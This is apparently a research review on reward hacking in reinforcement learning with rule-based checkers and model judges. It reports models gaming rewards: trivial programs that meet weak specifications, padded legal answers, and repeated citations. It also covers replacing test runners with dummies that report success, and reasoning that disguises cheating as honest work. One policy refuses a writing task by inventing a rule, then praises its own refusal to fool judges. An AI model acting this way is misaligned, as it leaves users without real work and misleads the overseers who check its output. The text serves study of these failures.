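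On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because the reward includes partial credit, the final average means the checker verified between 53% and 58% of the programs. But a verified program can still be useless. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the result not be negative. The policy wrote a program that always returns zero, which provably meets that specification.

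In another task, the policy had to calculate how much of a farm remained after some land had been set aside. The specification defined a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, with the formula *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1, and required the program's result to equal the helper's output. The policy wrote a program that called the helper. This returns the right number, but training was meant to teach the model to write the algorithm itself, and no rule required that.

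The partial credit had a similar but smaller effect. The policy settled on templates that compiled, whether or not they could be verified. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a simplified model that even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep a policy stuck at that step.

It is unclear how much of the rise to 0.581 came from such shortcuts. Tan examined five logged problems at each checkpoint, which was enough to identify the shortcuts but not to estimate how common they were. The answers to those five problems became short and increasingly similar during training, which is consistent with shortcuts contributing to the rise.

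Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks from the whole benchmark on how faithful the specification was to the description, how much of the solution it gave away and how hard the task was. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed, including only 196 of the 677 based on the same source of exercises as the first run. A second run on the filtered tasks started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The lower scores show how different the results of the same training method can look when the requirements cover more of what the owner meant. They don't measure how much the policy had been cheating, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the second run used a different answer format.

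### A model that looks like a lawyer

If the rules omit a requirement, the policy can neglect it without losing reward. A rule that measures a surface feature can reward the policy for changing its behaviour in ways that may have nothing to do with quality. This is a problem when the feature usually accompanies good work but the owner cares only about the work. If a user asks for three paragraphs, though, counting paragraphs checks exactly what the user wants.

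Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built such a rule by hand to show what it would do. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for looking like a lawyer:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The program expressed each count as a number of standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, with a limit of 3 in either direction. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct, or on whether it ended with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" as the prompt instructed.

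After 476 steps, the researchers tested the model on 320 new questions from 16 tasks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a final yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those with a final answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

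Accuracy collapsed because the model had almost stopped giving answers, and it isn't clear that it had become worse at law. The 65.7% figure comes from only about 35 responses, so it isn't evidence of improvement, and the same measure fell on a smaller test set.

Length had the smallest weight in the formula but changed the most, by 1.84 standard deviations compared with 0.56 for citations. Writing more words is easier than finding another case to cite. A low weight therefore does little to stop the policy from exploiting a feature that is easy to change.

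Sahoo and Shenk argue that avoiding an answer is the best strategy under this reward, and call it an equilibrium. They assume the model can write equally long and legal-sounding text with or without a final answer. A model that never answers then gets as much reward as one that writes the same padding and adds an answer. It gets more reward than a model that sometimes gives a short reply such as "Answer: Yes", because the short reply has few words and no citations or legal terms.

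The argument is sound, but the word "equilibrium" overstates what it proves. A long response scores the same with or without a final answer, so the reward gives the model no reason to keep the answer or to drop it. Something else must explain why 79% of all responses lost their final line.

The most likely explanation is that each response was limited to 256 tokens. The formula kept rewarding extra length up to about 308 words, which would not fit. Responses grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to around 250 in the second half, and eventually reached the limit. The answer had to come last, so the limit cut it off. The 256 tokens are a literal example of the shared resource in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the padding and the answer both had to fit in them and only the padding raised the reward.

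Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing itself or had merely reached the length limit. The result is equally bad for the owner of the rules either way, but the remedies differ. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. They also ran the training only once, with one model and one set of weights.

They propose three fixes and didn't test any of them in training:

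- Add a reward for correctness, worth +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Any positive weight makes it worthwhile to add a correct answer to a given text. For a bare correct answer to compete with a padded response, the weight must be above about 2.
- Subtract at least 0.5 when the final answer is missing. They would also put the answer first and stop rewarding length before the response reaches the limit.
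- Count only citations that exist in a database of cases.

The correctness reward is the strongest of these, but it requires a known answer for every training question, and a team that has those answers has little need to count citations. The incentive to answer is also weaker than it looks. A model that is right 55.6% of the time gains only 0.11 points on average by answering, before weighting, because it loses almost as many points on wrong answers as it gains on right ones.

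The penalty needs no answer key, so it would suit most frozen rules. It would probably get the model to give answers again, but it wouldn't make them correct, since a padded response that ends in a guess would earn full marks.

Checking citations against a database is demanding. On the smaller test set, the researchers extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed a check for the form of a real citation. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. A rule that checks only a citation's form still rewards a surface feature, though a different one.

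### Citing the same law again

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that checked whether citations were real, but the policy found a way to raise its score without learning much more law. The researchers wrote the rule themselves as one of several training aids, then ran a separate experiment to see what would happen if it stayed in force throughout training.

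The rule extracts each citation of a statute from the model's reasoning, looks for the closest match in a database and compares the name, number and wording. The reward is a ratio:

reward = genuine citations / all citations

If a rule scores an answer by the fraction of its statute citations that are genuine, a model can raise its score by repeating genuine citations, because the rule counts every mention separately. Inventing laws doesn't raise the score, but repetition can hide the effect of an invented one. An answer that cites two genuine statutes and an invented one scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it repeats one of the genuine statutes nine more times, it scores 11/12, or 0.92, with the invented statute still there.

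The trained policy did much the same. Hu and colleagues started from a Qwen3-8B model they had already trained on legal examples, then applied reinforcement learning with their usual task rewards plus this one rule. They compared that run with their own method, which drops an extra rule and returns to the best earlier version of the model once performance on separate questions stops improving.

| Measure | Before | Rule kept throughout | Rule dropped when no longer useful |
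|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the citation rule | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Applying the right laws | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

When the rule was used throughout training, its reward rose by 0.392, while the score for applying the law rose by 0.002. Repetition may not explain the whole increase in reward. Before training, an answer contained roughly 1.5 false citations. The same number among 12.46 citations would give a ratio of about 0.88, so the policy probably also invented slightly fewer statutes. This estimate is rough because it relies on averages over many answers.

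The task score didn't fall, unlike the accuracy in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, probably because Hu and colleagues kept rewarding the legal task itself. The policy therefore couldn't abandon that task to collect points for citations. The flawed rule still wasted space and made the answers tedious to read.

Counting each statute only once would stop the repetition, but the policy could then cite many different real statutes that have nothing to do with the case, because the rule checks only whether a law exists, not whether it applies. Hu and colleagues use a live judge to assess whether the cited laws support the conclusion, because they decided that fixed rules couldn't do this reliably.

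None of these rules came from the kind of drafter this method uses. People designed the two legal rewards, and Tan took the specifications from a benchmark. How a policy exploits a rule doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the experiments are still informative about that, but they can't show how often a language model would draft exploitable rules. Chen and colleagues tested synonym keys written by a model and found that they rewarded many wrong answers, which suggests that such errors are not rare.

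### Whether the misbehaviour spreads

Learning to exploit one reward could also make a model dishonest or harmful in other situations, which would be more serious than padded answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The evidence comes mostly from programming tasks in which the model can cheat, for example by tampering with the tests. This cheating is more blatant than repeating a genuine citation, so the results may overstate the risk from a flawed writing rule.

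The most worrying result is that models that learned to cheat in training also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in 2025 with models trained on the company's own programming environments. Yudelson and Ivanov ran a similar experiment on two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, and got a different result, which they report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

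Both models learned to cheat in many ways, sometimes by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. They also cheated on programming tasks they hadn't seen and, to a lesser extent, on other tasks where they could guess how the scoring worked. But their scores stayed close to zero on tests for sabotage, helping malicious users and similar behaviour, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Telling the model during training that cheating was terrible could have taught it to think of itself as bad, but doing so reduced the cheating only briefly and produced no wider misbehaviour.

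Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations. Their models discovered the tricks on their own, whereas in some runs Anthropic's first learned about them from specially written documents, which might lead a model to associate cheating with a malicious character. However, Anthropic also saw the effect in runs where the prompt supplied the information instead. The variety of tricks may matter too, since a model that needs many different ones might learn a set of techniques rather than a single identity. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on bad examples instead of with reinforcement learning.

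Sid Black and colleagues reproduced the Anthropic study with open models and found consistent cheating but only occasional wider misbehaviour. Their report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describes more of the wider misbehaviour in runs without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In those runs, the models reasoned openly about the cheating. With the penalty, they still cheated, but their written reasoning made the work look like an honest attempt to solve the problem.

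Teams usually train a model to behave well before they train it on particular tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether this helps. They taught gpt-oss-20b a short set of rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for breaking one of them.

This earlier training did little to prevent the behaviour the reward favoured. In one experiment, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as maths problems and rewarded models for answering them. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models that had learned the rules reached 60% in that time and roughly matched the original model after 120 steps. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that the rules didn't apply.

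The effects elsewhere were much smaller. The original model hardly became more willing to answer the same kind of request in its plain form, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training penalised harmful answers to plain requests. A second experiment, which had no such penalty, rewarded cheating in programming tasks. It made the models slightly more likely to take harmful actions in simulated workplaces, but severe misalignment stayed near zero. One model also lied more often afterwards, but the rewarded cheating may not be the cause, because ordinary training on bug fixes, with no deliberate opportunity to cheat, had also raised its rate of lying.

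The rules had some lasting effect outside the rewarded behaviour. Even after the programming experiment, the models that had learned the rules cheated about half as often as the original model on simple written tasks that invited cheating. Using about a quarter of the experiment's training for questions about the rules didn't reduce cheating in the programming tasks. The questions were single exchanges about good conduct, while the reward for cheating came from long programming sessions.

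## How rule errors affect training as it scales

A team that tests its rules once and finds that they misjudge 3% of answers can't conclude from that rate alone that a run ten times as long will suffer about the same harm. Each extra required rule rejects some more good answers. A longer run also gives the policy time to find loopholes that a short run would have missed. Once the policy exploits one, the share of bad answers that the rules accept can climb towards 100%, even if the rules stay the same.

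Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how frequent they are than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. Frozen rules are vulnerable because all their errors are reproducible, but many of those errors do little damage.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a checker might reject each correct answer with a 20% probability. An error is systematic if it depends on something else in the question or answer, such as the notation.

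By this definition, every error in a frozen rule is systematic. The shop's apology rule, for example, rejects "We regret the delay" every time.

The difference between systematic and random errors matters more as the run grows. Suppose an error shifts the reward for some phrase by 0.1 in each group. If the shift always has the same direction, it adds up to 10 after 100 groups and to 1,000 after 10,000. If the direction is random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is about 1 after 100 groups and 10 after 10,000. Training on a hundred times as many groups therefore makes the random error per group about ten times smaller but doesn't reduce the systematic error per group.

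Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do in group-relative learning. Everything depends on one number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If a checker accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. A correct answer then earns 0.5 more than a wrong one on average, instead of the 1 it would earn with a perfect checker. As long as J is above zero, correct answers still earn more than the group average and become more common, only more slowly. At zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and below zero, training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial noise and found the turning point where they had predicted it.

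Policies tolerate a lot of this noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied both error rates in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The policy's best average score on the programming tests was 0.892 when the checker made each kind of error 5% of the time, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%, where J is zero. These are peak scores, mostly from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

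In practice, random errors still reduce performance. In one experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same experiment, a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. Slower progress also leaves the final model worse if the team can't train for longer, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the shortfall permanent.

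A more basic weakness of J for frozen rules is that it measures them on one particular set of answers. If only 1% of the policy's bad answers pass at the start, J looks excellent. But the policy can learn to write the kind of bad answer that passes, and then J falls.

### What cancels within a group

Group-relative learning subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so an error that changes every reward in the group by the same amount cancels out. Suppose the shop has stored one customer's order number with a wrong digit. Every reply to that customer then loses the half point for quoting the number. Four replies that should have scored 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 instead score 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. The advantages are still +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the policy learns to apologise just as it would have with the correct number stored.

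If the shop had required a reply to pass every rule, the same typing error would have given all four replies zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from them.

Subtracting the average also removes part of the effect of random false acceptances. In the example with J at 0.5, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average and a correct one earns 0.7, and the subtraction removes the 0.2 common to both.

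The apology rule's error doesn't cancel, because the rule gives different scores to equally good replies within a group. If four replies say "sorry" and four say "we regret", the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, and this happens for every customer.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of answers from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checkers' errors within a group, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. With eight answers per group, that is equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent errors. Groups whose answers all got the same reward were more than six times as common as they would be if every answer had the same independent chance of passing. Some of this excess would occur even with a perfect checker, because answers to a very hard question tend to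 fail together.

### More rules and more prompts

Suppose an answer must pass every rule, and each rule wrongly rejects 3% of valid answers. If five such rules err independently, a valid answer passes all of them with probability 0.97⁵, or 0.859, so together they reject about 14% of valid answers. Ten rules would reject 26%, and twenty would reject 46%.

This calculation assumes that the rules' errors are independent. If all five rules made errors on the same unusual answers, the total error rate would stay at 3%, and if their errors never overlapped, it would be 15%. The extra rules also catch more bad answers, which is presumably why the team added them. The calculation shows only that a rule that seems accurate enough on its own can be too inaccurate as one of twenty.

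If a policy succeeds 30% of the time and the rules reject 60% of its successes, only 12% of its answers earn a reward. A 60% rejection rate is realistic for tests drafted by a model, since the Qwen models' test suites rejected between 58% and 81% of correct programs.

| | Answers rewarded | Groups of eight with no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | 30% | 0.70⁸ = 6% |
| Rules that reject 60% of successes | 12% | 0.88⁸ = 36% |

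With the faulty rules, the team pays to generate more than a third of its groups for no benefit.

This calculation assumes that rejections are spread evenly across prompts. When each prompt has its own frozen checker, some checkers can reject every response while the rest work properly. If 60% of the prompts have a checker that rejects everything, 62% of the groups contain no reward, but the policy learns normally on the other prompts. That may be better than evenly spread rejections if the broken checkers are scattered across different kinds of task. If they all belong to one kind of task, the policy won't improve on that task however long it trains.

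Adding prompts helps only when they introduce different errors that may offset each other. This can happen with separate checkers, but not with one set of rules for the whole task.

Wrong answer keys fall between these cases, because each one affects a single question but stays wrong for the whole run. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct reference answers in maths with wrong answers from the model itself. Replacing the answers to 10% of the questions lowered final average accuracy over five benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys.

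### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues made the clearest comparison of error types. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could insert one known error at a time and still measure the policy's true accuracy. They trained each model for up to 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four answers per question, then tested it on 500 new questions.

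| The checker's error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
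| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of the questions correctly.

Systematic false rejections did little harm here because the policy could avoid them. It stopped using the formatting mark and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

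Natural false rejections may be harder for a policy to avoid. It can drop a formatting mark, but it may have no alternative when a checker can't parse the only sensible form of an answer. In another study in the review by Gupta and Joshi, correcting a maths checker's natural false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

The false acceptances did much more damage. When near misses counted as correct, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rewards were then equal, and learning stopped. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy put the word at the start of otherwise ordinary working and received full reward whether or not the sum was right, so the rewards no longer drove improvement.

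Rewarding the word "Python" was worse because the policy wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. It got the reward without doing the arithmetic and lost its initial ability to do it.

To predict which words do this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern. They take the untrained policy's answers, calculate each answer's advantage using the perfect checker, and average over the answers that contain the pattern. A positive value means that answers with the pattern tend to be better than others in their group. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show the range:

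| Phrase that always earned the reward | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions continually. "Let me verify" had an equally bad conditional advantage, but it was rarer, and the policy stopped producing it before it became established. A rule that rewards bad behavior is therefore most dangerous when the behavior is already common in the policy's outputs.

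The initial error rate did not reliably predict how training turned out. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, yet the outcome got worse, especially for OLMo. The effect of an error also depended on the starting model. A Qwen model that already followed instructions never wrote "python", so the loophole involving that word had no effect. The same model did badly when near misses counted as correct, because it was already good at producing them.

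When "python" earned its undeserved reward only half the time, the policies didn't exploit it and training was close to normal, probably because solving the sums earns more reward once the policy gets more than half of them right. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. A frozen rule rewards a given trick every time, whereas a live judge that sometimes catches the trick may give some protection by being inconsistent.

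The researchers repeated the main experiments with three seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model and found the same pattern. Arithmetic is still a narrow basis for predictions about customer letters, and the researchers chose the errors themselves.

### Reward up, correctness down

A plateau wastes training, but a falling quality score behind a rising reward is more serious. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. The average reward is p. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is p × (1 − q). Reward rises while correctness falls whenever

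p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

Suppose the rules accept 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are correct. After some training, the rules accept 62%, and 34% of those are wrong. The higher error rate lowers correctness by about 0.60 × 0.04, or 0.024, and the higher acceptance rate raises it by about 0.70 × 0.02, or 0.014. Correctness has fallen to 40.9%, but the team sees the reward rise by two percentage points.

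They also derive when the wrong share grows. Let g, h and n stand for the directions in which the policy's weights would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. The wrong share grows if

q × |h − g|² + (h − g)·(g − n) > 0

The first term is never negative and, with the directions fixed, it grows with q, so exploitation tends to reinforce itself. The second term measures whether learning to avoid rejected answers also favours the wrongly accepted answers over the correct ones. This term can be negative, and if it is negative enough, it stops the growth.

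In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on the initial value of q. At 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. At 0.3, correctness improved at first and then declined, as with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revenue proxy, and a short trial run would have looked like a success. At 0.5, correctness declined from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues then tried a small language model on a task of replacing a sequence of digits. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately made the loophole easy to exploit by first training the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples exploited it.

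Even complete logs would not have exposed the problem without outside information. The same checker could produce the same training run whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong. The prompts, answers, rewards and weights would be identical in both cases, so no program that uses only this record and assumes nothing about correctness could tell them apart. A person who reads the answers could, but only by adding knowledge of what a correct answer is.

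In the proposed remedy, someone labels a sample of accepted answers right or wrong. The method calculates the change in weights that would make the wrong answers in the sample less likely, removes the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the normal update. Since acceptance still grows at the same rate, probability taken from wrong accepted answers goes to correct ones.

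| Training on the digit task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 2.2% |
| With an audit of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With an audit of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

The recovery is impressive, but it requires auditing a quarter of the accepted answers, which could mean more than a million audits in a run as long as R1-Zero's. A program could audit the digit task perfectly, but somebody would have to look up each of the shop's parcels. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and rules drafted by a language model do reject some.

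Egashira and colleagues tested a cruder remedy, replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one on some steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required doing it on every second step.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested checker errors that nobody had planted and found no detectable damage, although one might expect from the results above that any checker with a systematic false acceptance would ruin a long enough run.

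MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project added roughly 105 tests per exercise, which catch many wrong programs that pass the original tests. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original tests and another on the added ones. Both used the same 250 exercises and trained for 400 steps, with five seeds. Before looking at any results, Zhang chose the main comparison and decided to count a difference of less than 1.5 points as harmless.

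The policy trained on the leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other policy. On exercises that neither had trained on, it scored 0.20 points lower, and the true gap is probably below 0.75. The extra reward didn't reflect better programming, but the policy hadn't become noticeably worse at it either.

A shortage of false acceptances was not the reason. On exercises that Zhang had identified as leaky before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed these tests found that 47.6% were actually wrong. Most of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty or used inputs that the exercise didn't allow. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed was a false acceptance, so training encouraged only false acceptances in those groups.

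Yet the policy didn't learn to produce more of them. Their share of the rewarded programs was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models were already making the same mistakes. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, then trained those for 800 steps, and found no growth either. For one model, though, the evidence was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

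The theory of random errors seems to explain this, since J was well above zero. But it can't be the whole explanation, because J was also high at the start of the "python" runs, when few answers contained the word.

A better explanation is that no single trick passed the leaky tests for every exercise. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is useless for the next, so rewarding it teaches little that carries over. In the exercise that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. By contrast, "Certainly" works on every sum, and copying the hint works on every digit task. This explanation is an inference from comparing experiments that also differ in their models and tasks, and none of them tested it in isolation.

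If it is right, the design of the rules matters a great deal. Separate checkers for thousands of prompts resemble the leaky tests, as long as the drafter didn't build them all from one flawed template. A single set of rules for a whole task is more like the "Certainly" experiment. The shop's rules, for example, give full marks for "Sorry" and an order number, whatever the customer asked.

Gupta and Joshi sort the wider literature in much the same way. Random errors mostly slow training, exploitable false acceptances cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't exploit have a limited or gradual effect. They also note that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical.

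### Live judges have loopholes too

A live judge would not necessarily do better. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi include, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues trained policies on maths with either a rule-based checker or a judge they had trained for the task. The checker rejected some correct answers, which slightly limited the policy's improvement. The judge worked until about step 450, when its rewards began to diverge from the policy's true performance.

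*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reports the most thorough test for open-ended requests. The researchers treated the 0-to-9 scores given by a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller Qwen models to imitate it. They then used the smaller models as judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning first all failed. Their scores rose towards 9, while the large model's scores for the same policies eventually dropped. Increasing the judges' size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters delayed the drop and raised the peak before it, but didn't prevent it. Penalizing drift from the starting model didn't prevent it either, and nor did using rubrics that the large model wrote for each prompt.

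Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. The large model's scores kept rising too, but when the researchers inspected 100 answers from one policy, they found that all of them used the same strategy to get high scores. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, for example, the policy refused, citing an invented rule against writing text. It then added a line to make the response look finished and praised its own refusal. The large model still gave such answers high scores after several changes to its instructions.

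GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, also rated this policy highly. The policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% in creative writing, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1. It had therefore learned to get undeservedly high scores from the judge that supplied the reward, the judge meant to measure real quality, and an unrelated judge not used in the run.

This trick wouldn't work on a word count or a search for an order number, because neither depends on what an answer claims about itself. But those checks could pass a reply that consists only of "Sorry, 48213", which almost any judge would object to. Frozen rules and live judges have different weaknesses, and on this evidence it would be wrong to treat the judge as the safe option.

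### Which loophole the policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict a judge's failure before training. Judges of maths answers sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". But a policy can learn such a trick only if it happens to produce it and the judge then accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get the exposure:

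exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns 2.3. The policy should find the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

The untrained policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore added the patterns to its earlier training at different rates, then ran 36 training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. The policy exploited a loophole in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern it had been exposed to most. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The three runs without planted patterns had no exploitation.

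The policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before it began using that pattern often. In these runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step became common. Exposure predicts only which loophole the policy exploits first, though. In some runs, the policy later switched to another pattern that the judge accepted more readily.

All the exploitation happened on hard questions. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the advantage. Few answers to hard questions pass, so a trick that passes gets an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions, most other answers also pass, so the advantage is only 0.7 to 0.8.

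They didn't test frozen rules, but the measure should also apply to them, and it becomes simpler. When a frozen rule accepts a bad answer, exposure depends only on how often the policy writes that answer.

### Rare loopholes in longer runs

If the policy tries a trick in 0.1% of its answers and the rules always accept it, then at 256 answers per step the trick earns a reward about once every four steps, or about 77 times in 300 steps. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the earliest exploitation came after 234 rewards, so a 300-step run would probably end before exploitation began.

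A longer run may not. The table shows how many rewards a trick would collect if its frequency stayed the same.

| How often the policy tries it | 300 steps of 256 answers | 1,200 steps of 256 answers | R1-Zero: 10,400 steps of 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 768 | 3,072 | 53,000 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 307 | 5,300 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 31 | 530 |

At the scale of R1-Zero, even a trick that appears once in 10,000 answers would occur often enough to reach the range in which the small Qwen policy began to exploit its judges. In the shop's run of 200 steps and 51,200 replies, a trick that appears in 0.1% of replies would receive a reward about 51 times.

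These are rough extrapolations. The threshold comes from one small model and will vary with the learning rate and the task. The frequency will also change, rising if the rewards take effect and possibly falling to zero if the trick usually accompanies poor work, as "let me verify" did. With larger batches, the number of answers overstates the danger, because each update averages over more answers and gives each one less weight. The number of steps is therefore a better guide.

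Still, models can find new exploits late in long runs. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply, probably because they had discovered the fake refusals. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extended training in five simulated settings from 10 rounds to 100. Most scores peaked early, but the number of loopholes the models had discovered kept growing to the end. The 800-step runs on leaky tests are the main counterexample, but those tests had no general trick to find.

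Rules that reject too many good answers can cause training to reinforce loopholes more strongly. In the earlier example, the policy succeeds 30% of the time. If one of its eight answers uses a trick that always passes and the rules judge the rest correctly, the other seven all fail in about 8% of groups. If the rules reject 60% of the successful answers, that rises to about 41%. In these groups, the trick is the only rewarded answer, and its advantage is 2.6, the highest possible in a group of eight. A team that responds to bad answers by adding more and stricter requirements may therefore more strongly reinforce whatever still passes.

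## Testing the rules before training

Testing the rules before training lets a team fix a faulty rule in minutes, without stopping a run and before the policy can learn to exploit it. Frozen rules can score thousands of stored answers in seconds, so most of the work is collecting the answers and deciding what score each one should get.

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests:

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
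|---|---|---|
| 1. Score an answer known to be correct | Rules that reject everything | Rules that accept everything |
| 2. Score good answers of many kinds | Rules tied to one wording or method | Kinds of good answer that nobody collected |
| 3. Score near-misses and deliberate cheats | Loopholes the tester can imagine | Loopholes the tester can't imagine |
| 4. Compare a loose and a strict version | Cases where the requirement is unclear | Mistakes that both versions share |
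| 5. Change one check and rerun the tests | Checks that no test exercises | Checks that don't exist |
| 6. Have someone who hasn't seen the rules list the requirements | Requirements the drafter forgot | Requirements that everybody forgot |

### One answer known to be correct

Chen and colleagues tried the first step on the test suites that language models had written for short programming problems. They discarded every suite that rejected the benchmark's own solution, then measured how often the remaining suites rejected other correct programs.

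| Model that wrote the suites | Correct programs rejected, all suites | Correct programs rejected, surviving suites | Suites that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 81% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 71% | 3% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 58% | 1% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90% | 0% | 13% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 95% | 0% | 5% |

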